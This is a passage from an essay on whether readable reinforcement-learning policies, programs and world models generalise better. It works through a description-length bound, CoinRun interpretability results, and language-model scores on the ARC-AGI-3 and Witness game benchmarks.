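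More computation may not be enough when rules interact. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) had a language model with about 7 billion weights write whole simulators, and found that the model failed beyond about eight interacting rules. A larger model would probably manage more. PoE-World avoids writing one large program, but its model of Montezuma's Revenge runs to more than 4,000 lines, compared with under 100 for WorldCoder's. WorldCoder's program wrongly let the player fly around the map, an error anyone could find by reading it. PoE-World's program is better, but few people would read all of it.

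### From a readable model to an action

An agent's policy can be hard to read even when its model is short and correct. A person can know the rules of Sokoban, which fit on a page, and still not know which box to push first. When EMPA's planner looks for a long plan, it starts by examining up to 1,000 imagined states, and it doubles that limit when it repeatedly fails. A person would have to repeat this search by hand to predict its next move. Each rule of the model may therefore be simulatable by Lipton's definition while the policy as a whole is not. PoE-World's planner is even harder to predict in Montezuma's Revenge, because it replans only 40% of the time when a plan stops working.

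Unlike the maze table with the row "bottom left: go right", a plan shows where the agent is going, and a model shows what it expects to happen there. If EMPA walks away from the exit, for example, its plan may show that it is going to fetch a key, and its model may include a rule that keys open doors. If the rule is wrong, someone can correct it without changing the planner.

This advantage disappears if the model serves only to train a network. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also trained a PPO agent inside PoE-World's model of Pong, then continued its training in the real game. The agent overtook random play after 200,000 real steps instead of a million, but the resulting policy was an ordinary neural network.

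## Whether interpretable policies generalise better

Researchers often propose a program, a small tree or a short list of rules in the hope that it will be easier to read and also work on more levels. The reasoning behind this hope usually has two premises:

1. Readable policies are short.
2. Short policies generalise.

If both are true, readable policies generalise.

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced PROPEL, reports that its short racing programs crashed less often on unfamiliar tracks than a neural policy did, and that a solver proved a smoothness property of one program in 0.49 seconds. PROPEL also learned decision trees, which are readable too. On the same tracks, they generalised better than the network but worse than the programs. The paper acknowledges that even the programs left much room for improvement.

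### Readable policies are not always short

A policy's length here is the number of bits needed to write it in a language fixed in advance. If the language's grammar offers up to 16 options at each choice, each choice takes four bits. The wall-following program for Karel has 11 parts, so it takes about 44 bits.

A full decision tree 12 tests deep takes far more bits to describe than a small network with 12 weights, but a person can follow the tree's individual decisions more easily. If each test needs 20 bits to name an input and a threshold, the tree's 4,095 tests take about 82,000 bits. At 16 bits a weight, the network takes 192 bits, so the tree's description is more than 400 times as long.

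Good names also make a policy easier to read without making it shorter. The first premise is true of many policies that people call interpretable, but mainly because their designers kept them small.

### What a short description guarantees

There is a precise version of the second premise. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a generator draws n training levels independently. The test return is the policy's expected return over everything the generator can produce. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

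1. Take a program that someone chose before seeing the levels. Its training return is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that this average exceeds the test return by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. In practice, training picks a program because it did well on these levels, and among millions of programs some will do well by luck. To allow for this, divide a small total failure probability δ among all the programs, and give a program of L bits the share δ × 2^(−L).
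3. These shares add up to at most δ, as long as no program's code is the beginning of another's. For example, the codes 0, 10 and 11 get one half, one quarter and one quarter of δ.
4. For each program, choose t so that e^(−2nt²) equals its share. Taking logarithms gives 2nt² = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in the language satisfies

test return ≥ training return − √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

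Because this holds for all the programs at once, it doesn't matter how the search found the program or whether a person edited it afterwards. The table shows the allowance (the square-root term) for δ = 0.05. The last row is for a network the size of Mini and colleagues' maze solver, with 3.5 million weights at 32 bits each.

| Policy | Bits | 200 levels | 10,000 levels | 100,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
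| Wall follower | 44 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A longer program | 200 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Tree 12 tests deep | 82,000 | 12 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Maze network | 112 million | 441 | 62 | 20 |

If a 200-bit program earns a perfect return of 1 on 200 training levels, its test return is at least 0.40. With 10,000 levels, the guarantee rises to 0.92. An allowance of 1 or more guarantees nothing, since returns can't fall below zero. The readable tree's allowance is still at least 1 with 10,000 levels, so it gets no guarantee. The 12-weight network gets about the same guarantee as the 200-bit program, because the bound depends on how short a policy is, not on whether people can read it.

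### Why an empty guarantee does not predict failure

The maze network would have to train on almost four billion levels to bring its allowance down to 0.1. But the bound only gives a minimum for the test return, and the actual return can be far higher. CoinRun agents needed only about 16,000 levels to nearly close the gap between training and test performance, and the larger of two networks generalised better even though its weights take more bits to encode.

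Listing every weight also makes the description of a policy longer than necessary, because many different settings of the weights produce the same actions. The small Karel network has only 80 possible inputs and five actions. If it always takes its most probable action, a table of 80 rows describes it completely in about 186 bits, however many weights it has. Its allowance for 200 levels is then 0.57, slightly better than the 200-bit program's. Nobody can write such a table for a network that takes in pixels. A shorter description may still exist, but someone would have to find it before using it in the bound.

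The bound also does not count any knowledge that people build in before the levels are sampled, whether through the language's primitives or an object detector trained on other data. If the language had a single instruction for "follow the wall", the wall follower could be written in a few bits and its guarantee would improve. If people choose the primitives after studying the training levels, however, the calculation is no longer valid.

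### Short programs outside the training distribution

The derivation compares the average return on training levels with the expected return on levels from the same generator. A different generator has a different expected return, and none of the four steps relates the two expected returns.

This matters because the best-known evidence for programmatic policies comes from out-of-distribution tests. In TORCS, each program was trained on one track. With n = 1 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is at least 1.22 even for a program of zero bits, so the bound would guarantee nothing even if the tracks had been drawn at random. The Karel programs were trained on small grids and tested on much larger ones, where the bound doesn't apply, and some failed. In the results that Rajabpour and colleagues compiled, the average return of LEAPS programs fell from 0.81 to 0.21 in TopOff and from 0.45 to zero in Harvester.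 A short program can still depend on the size of the grid, for example by repeating a move eight times to cross it.

The shortcut in Pong is an even simpler counterexample. A policy that moves the paddle towards the opponent's height fits on one line, and anyone can understand it. Suppose, as before, that it takes 10 bits and a policy that follows the ball takes 12. After 200 training games, with results scaled between 0 and 1, the shortcut's allowance is 0.16 and the ball follower's is 0.17, so the bound is slightly tighter for the shortcut. The bound's guarantee is correct for new games against the usual opponent, but it no longer applies when the opponent stops following the ball, which is also when the shortcut fails.

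The second premise therefore holds only for new levels from the training distribution and when the policy is short compared with the number of levels.

### Whether varied training makes networks readable

Conversely, training that makes a policy generalise might also make it easier to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of this idea, the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will tend to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. They reason that people can usually understand only fairly general features, and that training doesn't push a network to learn such features if it can memorise the game levels it trains on.

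The researchers studied a CoinRun agent with five convolutional layers and no memory. Its network chooses actions and estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. They measured how much each activation in the third layer contributed to this estimate by raising the activations from zero to their actual values and adding up the effect of each increase. They then grouped the contributions into a few features. In a well-trained agent, these features detected coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

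To check that the agent used these features, they edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, and two researchers separately judged whether eight features of each agent made sense. For each set of levels, the table gives the average of the two agents' success rates and the average of the four sets of ratings. All the agents solved more than 99% of their training levels.

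| Training levels | New levels solved | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The overall trend is strong, but success on new levels and interpretability don't rise together at every step. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 percentage points and the features became no easier to interpret. Between 10,000 and 30,000, success barely changed while the interpretability ratings rose by 17 points. The ratings are also subjective. One researcher found 53% of the features of a 100-level agent interpretable, and the other found 9% for the same agent. Hilton and colleagues add that the raters could sometimes guess how many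 levels an agent had trained on, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Even if this explanation is true, it doesn't support the original argument. Under this explanation, varied training produces general features, which people find easier to interpret. Choosing an interpretable policy without making the training more varied may therefore not improve generalisation.

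An agent can also have interpretable features and still pursue the wrong goal. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level, so the network can base its estimate of success on either one or any mix of the two. An agent could have a clear coin feature and solve 99% of new levels, but still run past the coin when someone moves it, as CoinRun agents do.

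Direct tests of the hypothesis are scarce. Hilton and colleagues retrained an agent on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated artwork, hoping to improve a technique that generates pictures of what a unit responds to, but the pictures were still only clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that an agent can play CoinRun by recognising a few small patterns of pixels, so visual variety may help only when the task requires the agent to handle it.

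The closest later evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new images activated it more. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, against 50% for guessing. Networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than those trained on one million. This counts against the idea that more data always improves interpretability, but it is weak evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a larger collection isn't necessarily more varied and a million photographs are already far more varied than 100 CoinRun levels.

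Other researchers have used this approach without testing it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a similarly small network, which the researchers chose because it would be easier to analyse. The network learned the Procgen game Heist only when they gave it unlimited levels, and it then earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. Keshari's Heist agents, trained on 200 levels, had done no better than random play on new levels.

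### Agents trained on many levels or tasks

Networks can generalise better without becoming easier to interpret. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes agents trained on between one and 10,000 levels of games such as Capture the Flag. In every game, training on more levels substantially narrowed the generalisation gap and only slightly reduced training performance. The designers did nothing to make the policies easier to interpret. Distilling a network into a new network can also improve generalisation without making the policy clearer.

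DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team went much further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world on a vast range of generated tasks that differed in their goals and rules as well as their layouts. On new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players, without any change to its weights. *Kinetix* (2024) applied a similar idea to 2D physics puzzles. After training on tens of millions of generated tasks, its agent could solve some hand-designed ones it had never seen. Both policies are large neural networks, so a policy can generalise without being readable. These results don't establish whether the policies' features became more interpretable, as the diversity hypothesis predicts.

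### Language models on unfamiliar games

Language models now achieve the most striking scores on unfamiliar games, but they differ from the policies discussed so far, which mostly learned one task, or one family of tasks, from reward. A language model first learns from vast amounts of text and code, and it can reason in words while it plays, so its success is not evidence that a network trained on 200 mazes will generalise.

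ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games made by human designers. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on efficiency. For each level a model completes, the benchmark divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25% for that level. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

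Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives these results for Astra, a language model from OpenAI:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

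With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and they were not made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

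These results give some support to the idea that readable representations help with new tasks. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models made of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. That resembles what EMPA and WorldCoder do by design. But the highest scores came when the model could also keep reasoning that outsiders can't read. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, since the two harnesses handle long conversations differently. Astra's written rules also don't show how its network produced them.

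It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that developers could have trained newer models on similar puzzles, because the format was already public. In one test on other puzzles, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have worked them out by experiment and probably relied on its knowledge of similar games.

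*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since described in full the benchmark those other puzzles came from. The player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths the hidden rules allow. On 17 private games, the best of 18 models solved 24% of the levels and Astra 23%. A run ends at the first level a model fails, so these figures understate how many levels the models could have solved. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that Astra can handle any new game.

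Ning and colleagues also tested how well models play when they are told the rules instead of having to find them. Opus 5's score on their public test games rose from 59.9 to 97.8, while the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. Opus 5 therefore lacked almost nothing except a readable statement of the rules, but the smaller model could barely use one.

They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on 22 other games, rewarding only the outcome. Its score on the private games, whose rules did not appear in this training, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks. These gains are small, and an even smaller model did not improve at all, but the gains came without any change to make the model more interpretable.

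Human-written code can evidently overfit, just as a network can. The Decoder reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. This compares only one game of each kind.

### Repairing a policy

A readable policy does at least make it easier for people to find a failure and repair it. The Pong tree relied on the opponent's paddle even though it was short, but Kohler and colleagues could correct it by editing the program.

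People can sometimes do this with networks too, but it takes more work. Taufeeque and colleagues repaired their Sokoban network by strengthening a few weights, after studying its channels one by one. Hilton and colleagues traced several of their CoinRun agent's rare failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into it. Adding memory might prevent this failure, but it would mean training a new network. Their own edits only blinded the agent to hazards, and they leave open whether editing weights can make such an agent better.

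The size of the advantage is uncertain because the people who repaired these policies were mostly the researchers who had built or studied them. A fairer test would give one group of engineers a faulty tree and another group a network with the same fault, allow both the same time, and compare the repaired policies on levels neither group had seen.
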